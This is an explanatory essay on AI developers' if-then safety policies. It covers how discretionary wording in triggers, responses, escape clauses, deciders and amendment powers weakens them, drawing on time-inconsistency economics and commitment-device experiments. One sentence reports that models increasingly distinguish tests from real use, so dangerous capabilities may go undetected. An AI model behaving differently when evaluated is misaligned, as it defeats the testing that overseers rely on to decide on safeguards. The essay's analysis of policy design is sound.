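# How discretionary wording weakens if-then AI safety commitments

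## If-then safety policies and the places where discretion enters them

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises that if a future model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay or pause its work if they are not. The usual example is that if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. Since 2023, a dozen companies, including the best-known American developers, have published safety policies based at least partly on such commitments, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework.

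If-then policies came out of METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR said a developer should state in writing which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will test for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause if the protections fall behind, and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's policy, the first of its kind, to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page.

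A year later Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, stated the idea in general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The "if X, then Y, with delay if needed" formula above comes from this paper, though he credits another paper with the name. He also discloses there that he is married to Anthropic's president. For both METR and Karnofsky, much of the appeal was that people who disagree about AI could sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year expects the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks the danger is remote expects to pay for little more than some testing. Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough in the long run, and both presented them as practice for regulation.

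Twelve developers have published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed them in December 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these documents, counted the same twelve developers in September 2026. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a policy, and four more joined them later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing by the end of 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, still urged those two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

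Not all twelve policies are if-then commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the following July, in the Future of Life Institute's assessment, four of those six companies (all but G42 and Microsoft) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

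A single policy usually contains several if-then commitments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as nested, so that crossing a lower threshold may restrict a model to verified users and crossing a higher one may keep it from the public. Zhang's example of the second case is Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns.

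### The five parts of a commitment

Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, and it is a good example because he wrote it without a company's commercial or legal concerns. It begins with a trigger, the capability or event that brings the duty into force. In this case, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor interactively so that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky defines the loose terms. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent, and the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

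The next part of the commitment is the required response, meaning the safeguards, delay or pause that the trigger calls for. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear, which means stopping the training or deployment of a model until the required safeguards exist.

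His example contains no exceptions. It also leaves open who decides whether the trigger has occurred and who may rewrite the text, and any real policy has to settle both points. The middle column below completes the commitment in about the strictest form imaginable. The right-hand column replaces each part with discretionary wording, which lets the promiser decide, when the time comes, whether or how the promise applies. All the phrases are invented.

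| Part | Strict wording | Discretionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "if the model gives a novice a better than 10 percent chance of success" | "if we conclude that the model poses a material risk" |
| Required response | "we will not deploy or store the model until both safeguards pass an outside test" | "we will take measures appropriate to the circumstances" |
| Exceptions | "without exception" | "unless wider considerations weigh against delay" |
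| Person who decides | "the outside evaluator's finding is final" | "our chief executive makes the final determination" |
| Power to amend | "changes apply only to models whose training begins a year or more later" | "we may revise this policy as our understanding develops" |

A loosely worded trigger replaces a measurement with the developer's own judgment about whether a condition in its commitment has been met. Developers sometimes choose this openly. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, relies on qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts".

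Even a precise trigger creates only a weak duty if the response is left to discretion. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, defined capability levels and described a range of safeguards, but Karnofsky points out that it left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could choose additional protocols instead of a pause.

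An escape clause is a written exception that releases the promiser from a commitment in stated circumstances. In 2023, METR offered developers a model escape clause for the case where less careful rivals press ahead. Whether an exception creates discretion depends on its wording. "Unless a court orders otherwise" leaves the promiser nothing to decide. If the wording is "unless wider considerations weigh against delay", the promiser has full discretion, because no outsider could show that the considerations were absent.

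Every other part of an if-then policy depends on who decides, because even a 10 percent threshold holds only if the person reading the result applies it firmly. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found this weakness at two leading companies. They asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose role under the company's policy includes approving threat models. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

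The last place discretion enters is the developer's power to amend the policy. According to METR, all twelve policies provide for updates, which is to be expected given how young the science is. Developers use this power freely. By the time of METR's *Published company policies*, for example, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4, its ninth numbered version in three years. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the policy's binding text. That figure excludes 173 newly added commitments, and including them lowers the share to just under half. Zhu was also the only human coder, and checked the results with language models. Still, anyone relying on a particular commitment had reason to worry that the next version would weaken or remove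 it, even if the developer added others.

### Vagueness, doubtful tests and missing enforcement

Critics often complain at the same time that these policies are vague, that they refer to things nobody can measure and that nobody enforces them. Each complaint may be fair, but none is about discretion, and the remedies differ.

Vagueness in a commitment can be unintended. A drafter may write "substantial chance" for lack of a better term, and a later drafter can fix the problem by adding "greater than 10 percent". Until then, an auditor or a judge could interpret the phrase as well as the developer could. But readers can seldom tell from the text whether vagueness was intended. In March 2025, Meta replaced its published framework with an edited file under the same version number. In the definition of one criterion, "i.e." had become "e.g.", which turned a closed list into an open one. Zhu,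 who found the edit, coded it as immaterial. It could have been a copy-editor's correction or a small loosening, and a reader has no way of knowing which. It is usually easier to establish who gets to interpret the phrase, and if only the developer does, even unintended vagueness gives it discretion.

Technical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a test shows, and even a perfectly neutral judge would face it. Karnofsky explains that a model can look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger than it is because it has memorised similar problems. The problem has grown since he wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold for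 its models might soon be "difficult or impossible" (quoted in Zhang).

But a commitment can specify in advance how to treat uncertain test results. The strict commitment above could add that a capability counts as present until tests rule it out. Several companies did roughly this in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novice weapon-makers. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests put a model near the dangerous capability, before anyone has shown that the model has it. Results can still be uncertain under either rule, but discretion enters only if the text lets whoever made the commitment decide what an ambiguous result means after seeing it.

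Karnofsky treats the design of a commitment and its enforcement as separate questions. A developer could publish the strict column of the table and break every line without penalty, but employees and journalists could still point to the breaches. Even under a law with heavy fines, a developer that published the discretionary column could avoid ever committing a breach. California's SB 53 allows this second outcome because, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary, it requires developers to follow their frameworks but does not specify which standards those frameworks must include.

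### The argument against discretionary wording

METR hoped that adopting such a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react if scaling up became too dangerous. The argument that discretionary wording spoils this signal has four premises and a conclusion.

1. When a model reaches the trigger, the promiser's incentives will differ from those it had when it made the promise.
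2. A promise helps only if it changes what the promiser chooses at that later time.
3. Competition between developers widens the gap between the earlier incentives and the later ones.
4. Discretionary wording hands the later choice back to the promiser.
5. So a promise with discretionary wording fails when it is needed.

The premise about competition bears on how often the failure will occur and how serious it will be, but the conclusion does not strictly depend on it. All four premises are open to challenge, and the following sections test each against economic theory and the wording and history of real policies.

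## Time inconsistency: why a good plan is dropped when it falls due

The argument against discretionary wording begins with a change in the developer's incentives between the day it makes a promise and the day a model reaches the trigger. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it was the planner's best choice when she made it but is no longer her best choice when it falls due, even though she has learned nothing unforeseen since.

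Time inconsistency has two sources. The planner's tastes may change as the date approaches, or they may stay the same while the plan loses its use to her, because its whole value lay in influencing what other people did beforehand. Someone who calls off a picnic because of unexpected rain is not being inconsistent.

### Tastes that shift as the date approaches

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who decides how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and who may reconsider later. The person will generally abandon the plan, even if everything they expected about their future desires and means comes true.

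People can drop a good plan when it falls due because of how they discount the future. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. A person may value it highly because that day is her birthday, and this reason is as good in March as it is the night before. She may also give it little weight because September is a long way off, and that weight will grow as the day gets nearer. Only discounting by distance in time can upset a plan, and it doesn't if each further year of delay shrinks the value of a pleasure by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957, so she keeps to the plan. Strotz called this the harmony case and showed that no other way of discounting by distance has the same property.

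Economists now often use a simple formula for cases where a person's later choices conflict with her earlier plan. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to saving. The present gets a weight of 1, and the periods after it get weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ represents ordinary patience, while β, which lies between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of everything that does not happen now. Suppose δ is 1, β is 0.6, and a saver can give up 7 next year to gain 10 the year after. Today both amounts lie in the future, so she compares 4.2 with 6 and resolves to save. A year later she has learned nothing new about the amounts, but the sacrifice is now immediate and counts as the full 7, while the reward still counts as 6, so she puts off saving.

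According to Strotz, a person who knows she tends to drop plans when they fall due can respond in two ways. She can precommit, by removing her later option to drop the plan or arranging a penalty for dropping it. Or she can plan consistently, by choosing the best of the plans she will actually carry out. An AI developer that planned consistently would promise only the safeguards it expected to adopt anyway.

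A management team might well behave like Laibson's saver, since a pause reduces revenue this quarter and the harm it prevents may be years away. But the psychological research Laibson relies on concerns individual people and animals, so it is limited evidence about boards of directors. The argument against discretionary wording doesn't depend on that research, because planners whose preferences stay the same over time face the same problem.

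### Plans that work by being believed

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found the flaw in an argument economists had made against binding governments to rules. The argument, as Fischer recalled in 1988, was that discretion seemed to dominate any rule, because a government free to choose could always do what a good rule would have prescribed.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses there. Once houses are built, though, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People expect this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then put up the levees. If the government could convince everyone that it would never protect the plain, nobody would live there and it would not need protection.

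Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it freely. Hardly anyone proposes this, because a government that did it each time would soon have fewer inventions. Governments instead set the length of a patent before the inventor starts work, weighing the cost of the monopoly against the incentive to invent.

The government's aims are the same in both examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel prize, stresses that the problem can arise without a conflict between government and citizens or an unforeseen shock. Kydland and Prescott also rule out short-sightedness, since their policymaker takes the entire future into account at every step. But she cannot take into account how expectations of today's decision affected what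 people did yesterday, because they have already done it.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given everything that has happened so far, and given that later decisions will be made the same way. Such a policy is usually worse than the best policy the government could have fixed in advance. In their two-period model, the two policies are the same only if people's earlier behaviour does not depend on the later policy or does not affect the outcome. An AI developer's promise to pause therefore creates time inconsistency, and gives the developer something to gain from being bound, only if somebody acts on it, such as an engineer who takes a job or a legislator who shelves a bill because of it.

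### Learning something new

Time inconsistency is easily confused with learning, because from the outside both look like someone dropping a plan. *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (2008), a paper on decision theory, for example, traces time inconsistency to new information that is likely to appear after a person has made a plan for the far future.

Kydland and Prescott explain in a footnote that, under uncertainty, a plan can state what to do for each thing the planner might observe. News then only determines which part of the plan applies. Similarly, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a rule may prescribe the same action whatever happens ("no flood relief, period") or different responses to different circumstances, so long as it fixes them beforehand. An if-then commitment is a rule of the second kind. It already provides for the news that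 a model has reached the trigger, so that news alone cannot be a reason to abandon it.

A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner now wants to drop it but would earlier have wanted it kept, even knowing what she knows now. If she would also have dropped it earlier given that knowledge, she has changed her mind because she learned something.

Decision theorists have a formal version of this test, which *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) states as an axiom. Take two plans, f and g, and an event E. A dynamically consistent person prefers f to g after learning that E has happened if and only if she already preferred "f if E happens, otherwise g" to plain g. The axiom covers one person's preferences and leaves out other people's reactions to them. When a plan works through other people's expectations, the test must also require the earlier planner to answer while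 those people are still deciding, because once the houses are built, even the government that first refused to build levees would want levees.

Laibson's saver fails the test of consistency. A year ahead, she would want to save even if she knew her income would be just what she expected, yet she doesn't save when the time comes. The government on the flood plain also fails, because it would still want to be known as a government that never builds levees even if it knew exactly how bad the storms would be. But if engineers discover a cheap way to make the plain safe, the earlier government would have withdrawn its refusal had it known. A later government that withdraws it for this reason is acting on new information, so it is consistent.

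The test is harder to apply to a company. Nobody can interview the earlier planner, and the present management, which has an interest in the answer, usually speaks for her. New information also tends to arrive at the same time as the temptation to drop the plan. By the time its model reaches a trigger, a developer has learned a good deal about the model, the safeguards and its rivals, so it can nearly always point to something new. It helps to check what the developer foresaw when it made the promise. If it expected then that rivals might not pause, their failure to pause is not new information. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitment, which Zhu documents, could be inconsistency or learning, and one can tell which only from the history of the revision.

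Learning is also the best reason to keep some freedom. Strotz thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

### The inflation model

Barro and Gordon turned Kydland and Prescott's idea into a model that takes only a few lines of algebra. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), the public forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and the government then chooses actual inflation, π. With the cost of inflation scaled to its simplest form and the benefit of surprise held constant, the government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

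loss = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows at an increasing rate as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, where b is positive. Unexpected inflation can lower unemployment, and it reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

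A government with discretion chooses π after the public has settled on πᵉ, so it treats πᵉ as a constant. A little more inflation adds to the loss at the rate π and reduces it at the rate b. The government therefore raises inflation until π = b, whatever the public expects. The public can do the same calculation, so it expects b. With no surprise, the second term is zero and the loss is b²/2.

Now suppose the government can follow a rule that people believe. Actual and expected inflation are then equal, so the second term is zero whatever π the rule sets. The remaining loss, π²/2, is smallest when π is zero, which makes the loss under the rule zero. Under discretion the loss is b²/2, with no offsetting benefit, because nobody was surprised.

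Announcing zero inflation does not help a government that keeps its discretion. If the public believed the announcement, the government's best choice would still be π = b, and its loss would be b²/2 − b² = −b²/2, which is lower than the loss of zero from keeping its word. Barro and Gordon call the difference, b²/2, the temptation to renege, and point out that a rule is credible only if the enforcement behind it is at least as large. With b equal to 2, the loss is 2 under discretion, 0 under a rule that people believe, and −2 for a government that successfully deceives them.

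The model makes the strong assumption that the public knows b and can work out the government's choice exactly. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how policymakers will respond to changing conditions. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as a rule that gives no guarantees about future behaviour. That description would also fit a safety policy whose required response is to "take measures appropriate to the circumstances".

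### A developer that promises to pause

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI developer. The figures below are illustrations in arbitrary units, not estimates.

Suppose the developer gains 30 if people believe it would pause at the trigger, because good engineers join, cautious customers sign contracts, and lawmakers leave it alone. These gains come before any dangerous model exists. Later, with probability one half, one of the developer's models reaches the trigger. It then loses 20 if it pauses and 8 if it continues. The 8 is the developer's own share of the expected harm, for instance through lawsuits. The example leaves out the rest of the harm, which falls on other people.

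If people believe the developer's promise to pause, the promise is worth 30 − ½ × 20 = 20 to the developer. Without a promise, nobody expects the developer to pause, and it does not. It then gains nothing at the start and has an even chance of losing 8, for an expected value of −4. The commitment value is what the developer gains from being bound rather than free to choose later, which here is 20 − (−4) = 24.

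When the trigger is reached, the developer already has the 30 and will keep it whatever it does. Pausing would lower its payoff by 20 and continuing would lower it by 8, so it is 12 better off breaking its promise. Outsiders can work this out beforehand, so they do not believe a promise that nothing enforces. The developer therefore never receives the 30 and ends up with −4, just as if it had promised nothing. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the inflation model, although the first column shows losses and the second shows gains.

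| What happens | Government's loss | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the promiser would break it | −b²/2 | 26 |
| People believe the promise and the promiser would keep it | 0 | 20 |
| People do not believe any promise | b²/2 | −4 |

A developer can't achieve the outcome in the top row as long as people understand its incentives. If it could fool them, it would get 30 − ½ × 8 = 26.

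The developer's behaviour at the trigger is due to time inconsistency, not to learning that its model has reached the trigger. Even if it knew at the outset, before anyone had decided whether to trust it, that the model was certain to reach the trigger, it would still want to be bound. A promise that people believed would be worth 30 − 20 = 10, against −8 for no promise.

A larger benefit from being believed does not make the promise more credible. Even if being believed were worth 300, the developer would still save 12 by continuing at the trigger, because the example assumes that none of that benefit is still to come. If the developer would lose at least 12 in future trust by breaking the promise, it would pause. So when a company argues that it would never break its promise because trust is vital to its business, the strength of the argument depends on how much of the benefit of that trust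 is still to come.

Otherwise it needs a penalty, and the smallest one that works is 12. Continuing then costs 8 + 12 = 20, the same as pausing, and the developer keeps its promise, assuming it does so when the costs are equal. It therefore never pays the penalty. A penalty of 11 is worse than none. Continuing would cost 19, still less than 20, so the developer would continue, and outsiders would know this. It would lose the 30 and also face an even chance of paying 19, for an expected result of −9.5. A contract, a law or a public reputation might supply a large enough penalty, but each has difficulties.

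### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that a developer can sincerely intend to pause, even if it insists that it is not bluffing. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will read her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She is free to change her mind afterward and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

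She has a strong reason to intend to drink, since she would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. By the afternoon, though, drinking will not affect whether she gets the money, so she will have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Because she can see this tonight, Kavka thinks that she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In his view, people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention depends on their reasons for acting, much as a belief depends on evidence.

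The million dollars corresponds to the 30 that the developer collects early, and the toxin to the pause. The developer promises to pause only if a model reaches the trigger, whereas the woman must intend to drink unconditionally. The developer still faces the same problem, because Kavka had already found it in conditional intentions in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), where a nation threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack.

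Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reports that philosophers still disagree about what exactly stops a person from forming the intention to drink. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, pointed out that the puzzle matters for theories of action. If someone could form the intention and act on it with no reason to drink, it would be false that doing something intentionally always means doing it for a reason. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticised replies by the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, as well as the lessons Kavka drew from the puzzle.

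In *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (2010), the blogger James Somers summarises Gauthier's reply that a woman who really had formed the intention to drink the toxin would be committed to drinking it. If that is right, a rational developer could promise to pause and then do so, even with no penalty for breaking the promise. It would still have to persuade outsiders that it was this sort of developer, and they have no brain scanner to detect its intentions, so they can judge only by its record and its incentives.

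The puzzle is useful for thinking about safety policies because it shows that a promise can fail without anybody lying. An executive who has never thought ahead to the trigger may sincerely promise a pause. Another who has worked out that a breach will carry no penalty may be unable to make that promise sincerely, even if she would like to.

The puzzle also depends on the billionaire's ban on certain workarounds. In Kavka's story, the victim's son suggests a contract that would give all the family's money to the political party they like least if the victim doesn't drink the toxin. That would work, but the billionaire's terms forbid it, as well as the use of hypnotists or hired killers. AI developers face no such ban and can arrange penalties for themselves.

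### A developer that would pause anyway

A developer that cares enough about the harm has no time inconsistency. Suppose it counts harm to other people as its own loss, so that it would lose more than 20 by continuing, compared with 8 for the original developer. At the trigger, it then loses less by pausing. Outsiders who know this expect it to pause whether or not it has promised to, so it gets the full 20 without a promise. Its commitment value is zero, and no penalty is needed. Discretionary wording does no damage here, because the developer would use its discretion to do what a strict promise would have required.

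This objection is sound, and anyone who trusts a particular developer that far has little reason to worry about the wording of its policy. But the developer gets its 20 only if outsiders can tell what kind of company it is. If they mistake it for the one that bears a loss of 8, it does not receive the 30, but it still pauses at the trigger because it cares about the harm. Its expected result is then −½ × 20 = −10, which is worse than the −4 of its less scrupulous rival. A binding promise would raise this to 20, a gain of 30, and the developer would never incur the penalty for breaking the promise because it never meant to continue. So a careful developer that outsiders cannot recognise has more to gain from strict wording than a careless one. If it refuses to be bound, it must have another reason, most likely that it expects to learn something before the trigger that would change its mind.

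The developer also has to keep caring about the harm. The board that writes the policy may put the harm above 20, but by the time a model reaches the trigger, a new board may put it at 8. A developer that puts the harm at 15 cares more than the original developer, and its temptation to continue is 5 rather than 12, but its unenforced promise is still not credible.

Governments could raise a developer's own expected cost by making it liable for more of the damage. An increase from 8 to 20 would have the same effect at the trigger as a penalty of 12. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. No court could collect damages after such a catastrophe, but in the model liability deters the developer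 beforehand, when it is deciding whether to deploy.

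## Commitment devices: what makes a promise bind the one who made it

The hypothetical developer keeps its promise to pause only if it would lose at least 12 by breaking it. Whatever imposes that loss is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a future option or increases the loss from choosing it, so that the promiser carries out its plan.

The economist Thomas Schelling put commitment devices at the centre of bargaining theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who has visibly given up the power to make concessions may get a better deal than one who can still make them. Promises can also need a device that binds the person making them. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will talk to the police. Both want the victim's silence to be certain, but a sincere promise can't guarantee it. Schelling's solution is for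 the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful on the spot, which gives the kidnapper material for blackmail. He also pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued, without which few people would dare to lend them money or sign contracts with them.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster started with how a single person binds himself. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship toward them, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. For Elster, binding oneself means acting now to make it more likely that one will carry out a certain decision later. He added several conditions, including that the act must set off some process in the outside world. A firm resolution fails this test because it exists only in the mind of the person who may later drop it. Publishing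 the resolution could pass if somebody will react to a breach.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device more narrowly than Schelling does. The device must make some future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", and it must serve to control the person's own behaviour, with no strategic purpose toward others. The paper therefore excludes the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Russians built to deter an attack. It would also have to exclude most AI safety policies, since a promise to pause gains its value from how engineers, customers and lawmakers respond. Schelling's wider definition fits these policies better.

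Bryan and colleagues' review places commitment devices on a scale from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits its interest if the owner misses a monthly deposit is hard. A separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because the only penalty for raiding it is a bad conscience. The review adds that the terms of an arrangement often don't show whether it is a commitment device, since that depends on why the person entered into it. Much the same is true of a safety policy, which a company might adopt to restrain itself or to help with recruitment.

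### Removing, pricing, delegating and delaying

The most reliable way to prevent a choice is to make it impossible, as Ulysses did. An AI developer can seldom do this. It can delete a model's weights, but it can train another as long as it has its staff, data and computers.

Attaching a penalty to the choice is more often practical. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run, promising a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. The penalty has to outweigh the temptation. If Rachel is so tired by the sixth mile that she would pay more than $1,000 to walk, she will walk and lose the money as well.

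A promiser can also give the decision to somebody else. The standard example is the conservative central banker in Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). The inflation model from the previous section shows why a government can gain by appointing somebody who values surprising the public less than it does. A government with discretion sets inflation equal to b, the value it places on surprise. If b is 2, its loss is 2²/2 = 2. If it instead appoints a banker who values surprise at only 0.5, the banker sets inflation at 0.5, the public expects this, and the loss by the government's own standards falls to 0.5²/2 = 0.125.

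In this simple version, the ideal banker would place no value on surprise inflation. But Rogoff's model also includes economic shocks, and a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little to protect employment from them. His best banker is therefore more conservative than the public but still gives some weight to employment. Delegation also fails if the government can overrule the banker whenever higher inflation would be convenient, because the public will expect it to do so and her views won't matter.

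Delay is the mildest of these methods, because the promiser keeps both the option and the right to choose it but has to wait. Norway's parliament, for example, can vote on a proposed constitutional amendment only after the next general election. Waiting works well against a temptation that will soon pass. But a developer may be tempted to continue for as long as its rivals are close behind. In that case, a delay would mainly help by giving employees, customers and regulators time to respond.

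### Savers and smokers who bound themselves

In the experiments, people bound themselves to save money or give up a habit, which is very different from running an AI company. But researchers could assign the devices at random and measure their effects.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a small rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction, and 202 clients (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the control group, a difference equal to 81 percent of what the offered group had held in the bank at the start.

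The result is less solid than it sounds. It was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the average gain was not significant when compared with a group of clients who were visited and urged to save but given no new account. Half of those who opened the locked account never made a second deposit. *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (Dupas and Robinson 2013) reports that the effect had faded to a statistically insignificant 33 percent after two and a half years.

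The same bank later tried a harsher device on smokers, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Its marketers approached people smoking in the street and offered 781 of them a deposit account that paid no interest. Those who signed up were due to take a urine test for nicotine after six months. If they passed, they got their money back. If they failed or missed the test, all of it went to charity. Only 83 people (11 percent) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

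The main result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when people no longer had money at stake. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where 9 to 15 percent passed, depending on how one counts people who took no test. That is an increase of more than a third. Even so, 66 percent of the smokers who signed the contract failed to quit. A bank employee also visited most signers every week to collect deposits. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers, it is still unknown how much of the effect came from those visits rather than the money.

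### Whether stricter devices work better

People who want to bind themselves often prefer the stricter device, as Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* They gave American adults $50, $100 or $500 to divide between an account that allowed withdrawals at any time and one that restricted early withdrawals. When both accounts paid 22 percent interest, people put 39 percent of their money into the restricted account if it charged a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal, 45 percent if the penalty was 20 percent, and 56 percent if it allowed no early withdrawals.

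This preference for strictness vanished when the restricted account paid 23 percent interest. It then attracted about 60 percent of the money whatever the penalty. Beshears and colleagues attribute this to the extra interest, which drew in people who did not want to bind themselves and who deposited less the stricter the account was. Safety policies may attract a similar mixture of companies. Publishing one brings benefits such as goodwill and easier recruitment, and a company that wanted only those benefits would prefer loose wording.

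The experiment closest to discretionary wording came in a second round with new participants. One group could use a "safety valve" account, which forbade early withdrawals except in a financial emergency, and only the savers judged whether they had one. To withdraw early, a saver had to type a sentence attesting to an emergency, but the website would accept any text. This account attracted 45 percent of the money, compared with 54 percent for an account with no exceptions, apparently because savers guessed that the safety valve account would not stop them from withdrawing early.

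They were right. The researchers had randomly assigned about half the participants to receive all their money in the unrestricted account, whatever they had asked for, to test whether each restricted account reduced withdrawals. The account with the 10 percent penalty and the one with no exceptions both did. People offered the account with the safety valve withdrew at much the same rate as those given only the unrestricted account.

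The Philippine savings account also allowed exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but the client had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from a local official. According to Ashraf and colleagues, nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but an exception that requires a document from a third party seems much less likely to undo a commitment device than one the saver can invoke by typing a sentence.

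Strictness can also make a commitment device less effective. Dupas and Robinson worked with 113 savings clubs in rural Kenya, whose members were saving for things like mosquito nets. Some members received a metal box with a padlock and the key. Others received the same box, but a programme officer kept the key and opened the box only once the member had reached their goal. After a year, the members who held their own key had spent 66 to 75 percent more on preventive health products than the control group. The box had no significant effect when the officer held the key.

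This was probably because illness is the main financial risk in the area, and people hesitated to lock away money they might need if a child fell sick. A different account let members withdraw money only for health costs. It cut the share of people who could not afford a treatment they needed by 12 percentage points, from 31 percent in the control group. Three quarters of the people who still had a locked box after six months turned down the researchers' offer of the key. They valued the restriction even though, on average, it was not helping them buy more.

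People may also choose a device too weak to bind them. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income Filipinos a savings account with fixed instalments and let them choose their own penalty, subject to a set minimum, for falling three payments behind. Of the people who received the offer, 27 percent took it up, and average savings rose by 429 pesos, about three times the effect of a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. Yet 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Four in five had chosen the lowest penalty allowed.

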